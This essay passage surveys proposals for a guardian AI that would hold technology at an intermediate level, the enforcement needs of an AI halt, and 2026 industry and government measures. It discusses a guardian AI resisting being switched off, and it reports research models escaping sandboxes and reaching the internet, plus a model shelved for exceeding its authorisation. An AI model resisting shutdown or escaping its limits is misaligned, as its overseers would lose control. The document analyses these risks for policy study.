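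To keep the steward from growing more intelligent, its makers would build it only a bit smarter than people and give it the goal of keeping itself and humanity much as they were. It would want more intelligence only to meet an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. This exception could be a serious loophole, since the steward would presumably decide what counted as a threat. The steward would also research the Transcension slowly with selected scientists. The Transcension would go ahead only if the steward and the vast majority of people agreed.

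Goertzel (2011) returned to the idea seven years later in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, arguing that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. His "AI Nanny" would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to factories, cars and buildings. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

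In the 2011 essay, Goertzel called a permanent or very long restriction on technology undesirable. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considered a nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

He described the nanny as "mildly superhuman", but in 2011 he suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. He compared its work to supervising a room full of chimpanzees. People would have no hope of resisting a mind that far ahead of them, especially one with an army of robots. The nanny would therefore take the world past the intermediate range and then prevent any further progress.

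Goertzel thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that keeps good goals while rewriting itself. According to the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that a safe nanny would seem to require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. A nanny that barely changes does avoid the hard problem of preserving its goals through repeated self-improvement. But it still has to predict what a strong majority of people would oppose if they were informed, which requires a good understanding of human values. Because the nanny would run the world, a mistake about those values would matter a great deal.

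Goertzel answered the worry that power would corrupt the nanny much as Yudkowsky had answered den Otter, by saying that an AI has no particular reason to be selfish. This doesn't help if its makers specify its goals badly. Goertzel wanted the nanny to stay open-minded about whether it was misinterpreting its goals, but admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He also imagined somebody discovering a fatal flaw just after the nanny started work, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his only answer was "Oops."

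The longer a nanny runs, the greater the danger. If it has a 0.1% chance of going disastrously wrong each year, the chance over 200 years is about 18%. Goertzel was relaxed about the wait because he expected people to live well and not die during it. If 200 years passed without anyone learning how to create a safe superintelligence, he suggested restarting the nanny for another couple of centuries.

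### A shield that hunts its rivals

The 2010 LessWrong essay *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* considers what would happen if AI could not improve itself without limit. "FOOM" is slang for an explosive takeoff. The essay treats an explosion as likely enough, but points out that computer hardware or software might have an upper limit. AI could then get stuck in the intermediate range without anyone choosing to stop it there.

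The author expected the numbers in this example to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a supercomputer performs 10^20 operations a second, and an AI on it improves itself until it reaches a hard limit at 10^25. Yudkowsky's plan for a friendly superintelligence was to have it work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Suppose that would take 10^36. The AI would be 100 billion times too slow, but it might still be able to take over cars, satellites and factories.

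The author therefore proposed a stopgap, a "shield AI" that would hunt down and destroy any AI that was growing too powerful too quickly. It would value keeping the world roughly as it is. Its makers would limit its growth by forbidding it to take more than a fixed amount of each of several thousand kinds of resources.

Those limits could prevent the shield from working. Suppose it may use at most 5% of the world's computers, and a rival that starts with 0.01% doubles its share every day. The rival will overtake the shield in nine days, so the shield has to find it before then. A higher limit would give the shield more time but make it more dangerous to everyone else.

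People would retire the shield by overpowering it. The author expected that once somebody had designed a provably friendly AI, millions of people would want to activate it and contribute enough resources to defeat the shield. But if AI has an upper limit and the shield is already close to it, no later system could be much stronger. The author recognized that the shield might then be impossible to remove, even with extra resources.

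One commenter found the plan unacceptable because they hoped to become one of the AIs the shield would destroy. Den Otter, who wanted to become a Power, would have had the same complaint.

### Whether people could remove a guardian

A guardian has to defeat anybody who tries to build a stronger AI, including governments and large companies. If it can do that, it can probably also defeat people who want to switch it off. Goertzel's nanny would have an explicit reason to try, because one of its goals is to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and these would include a device for disabling the nanny.

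The nanny's inhibition against doing things that a strong majority would oppose might keep it from resisting if most people wanted it gone. But Goertzel's list doesn't specify which goal takes priority, and the nanny could conclude that people would want it to stay if they understood the danger as well as it did.

Goertzel thought it natural for his steward to depend on people for its survival. This offers a possible answer, because the people who supply its electricity can cut it off. But a group that wants to build a forbidden AI can do the same. The owners could divide control of the off switch among ten governments and require seven of them to use it together. No single government could then disable the steward, but any four that benefited from its rule could keep it running.

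It would also matter who installed the guardian. Goertzel thought that either one party would do it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate much more closely than they do now. The first course would be a seizure of world power, which is one of the things a guardian is supposed to prevent. Governments that could cooperate that closely might be able to limit AI without a guardian.

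A weaker system could help them. In a 2007 talk put online by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, James Hughes proposed that governments and security companies develop ways to detect and counter dangerous machine minds, building on the networks that already dealt with computer viruses. Such a network would be much easier to remove than a nanny because it would be made up of many separate organisations and tools. But people would have to decide what it should look for and act on what it found.

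### What a lasting halt would need

In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) argues that humanity should not build highly capable machines until someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. He would welcome an indefinite postponement but doesn't count on one, because the machines would give their creators immense power and arms races are hard to resist.

Hibbard (2003), who had proposed AI that values human happiness, wrote in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that a ban was impossible. He thought people would struggle to agree on where to stop a technology that kept making them richer, and outlaws would carry on anyway. He favoured regulation, which he expected to work partly because outlaws would have to hide their large computers, skilled staff and use of networks, while lawful projects could have the resources of governments and big companies.

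Hibbard's argument for regulation also makes a ban look more feasible, since outlaws would have to hide just as much under a ban. But regulation lets lawful projects stay ahead, while under a ban even a slow outlaw project will eventually overtake everyone else unless somebody finds it. A ban therefore needs much better enforcement than regulation does.

Stopping also requires a limit that people can measure. A limit on ability would be closest to what people care about, but tests of ability are imprecise, and developers can only run them after training a model. If measured time horizons are too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler thought possible, developers would have to stop at a measured 43 hours to avoid passing a true horizon of 100 hours. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to check in advance, but better algorithms will allow developers to build more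 capable models without exceeding it.

Inspectors would then have to verify that everyone was obeying, which would require knowing where the large collections of AI chips were and whether their owners were using them to run permitted models or train forbidden ones. Hibbard expected whistle-blowers to expose most secret projects in open societies. In closed societies, inspectors would probably have to rely more on counting chips, which is feasible only if governments control who makes and buys them.

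Falling costs make all this harder every year. If training a forbidden model costs $10 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $14 million after six years. In 2010 a commenter on the shield essay worried that a small group could afford enough computing power for human-like AI, and asked whether anything short of a worldwide police state could stop it. Another replied that the estimate of the necessary power was far too low, but that this might delay the problem by only 15 to 30 years.

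A halt could slow the fall in costs if it also restricted research on algorithms and chips, not just the training of large models. If costs only halved each year, the price would take ten years instead of about six to fall to around $10 million. But restricting research means monitoring people with ordinary computers and good ideas, who are much harder to find than data centres. Without these restrictions, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller collections of chips as costs fall.

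Campaigning for a halt can also backfire. Another commenter on the shield essay warned that leaders who hear that AI is powerful enough to ban may decide they need to build it.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their work quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into real systems. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28.

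OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of agents to look for other ways out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

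OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October.

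According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This did not stop the series from advancing. By late November, Zvi was already reviewing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could eventually help verify a halt, since they would know what happens inside the companies. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

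The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they would meet by November. (Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general.) The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

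Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries keep to this, it will reduce the risk that an AI starts a war by mistake, but it doesn't limit how intelligent the AI can be. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

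American controls on chips come closer to what a halt would need, but they are meant to restrict a rival, and they leave American companies free to continue developing AI. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule shows that a government can try to control chips far beyond its borders. China threatened countermeasures.

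| Measure | Limit on AI's abilities | Outside checks | Control of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | None after 1 October | METR and Redwood found weaknesses but had not verified the repairs | None |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None, only a decision about one model | None required | None |
| White House accord | None | Auditors, on a voluntary basis | None |
| US–China talks | None, only a rule about military decisions | Plans to share testing methods, but no inspections | None |
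| US export rule | None | Export licences | Only to limit China's access |

None of these measures deals with falling training costs. Trump suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a sale makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it would be a mistake under a halt, because developers will probably be able to do more with the same chips by then.

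### Staying in the most dangerous range

If the intermediate range is the most dangerous, stopping there seems perverse. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, a fifty-year halt would carry a 64% chance of catastrophe. A guardian might lower the hazard from terrorists and rival AIs, but the guardian itself could go wrong.

The hazard rate might fall during a halt even without a guardian, because defenders would no longer have to deal with a more capable model every few months. But criminals would have more time to steal the existing models or learn how to misuse them.

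People could also halt AI development below the intermediate range. If the hazard rate below the range is 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is about 10%. The AI systems of late 2026 are still below the range in most respects, so there may be time to do this, though their skill at finding software flaws already makes them dangerous.

A lower limit is harder to enforce in one way, because weaker models are cheaper to train and more groups can afford to break the rules. But a group that breaks them starts further from superintelligence. If it needs two years to get there instead of six months, inspectors have four times as long to find it.

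Stopping early also means giving up help from more capable AI. A low limit on AI capabilities may fall below Carlsmith's "sweet spot" for safety research, in which case people would make slower progress with weaker AI. They would still face any other dangerous technologies they invented in the meantime.

People who disagree about where the danger peaks could still agree on limiting AI to a level below the moderately superhuman range. Someone who thinks danger keeps rising with intelligence would prefer to stop below that range, but would rather stop within it than go on to superintelligence. Someone who thinks the range itself is most dangerous also has good reason to stop before reaching it, but once AI is there, the same belief may be a reason to keep going.
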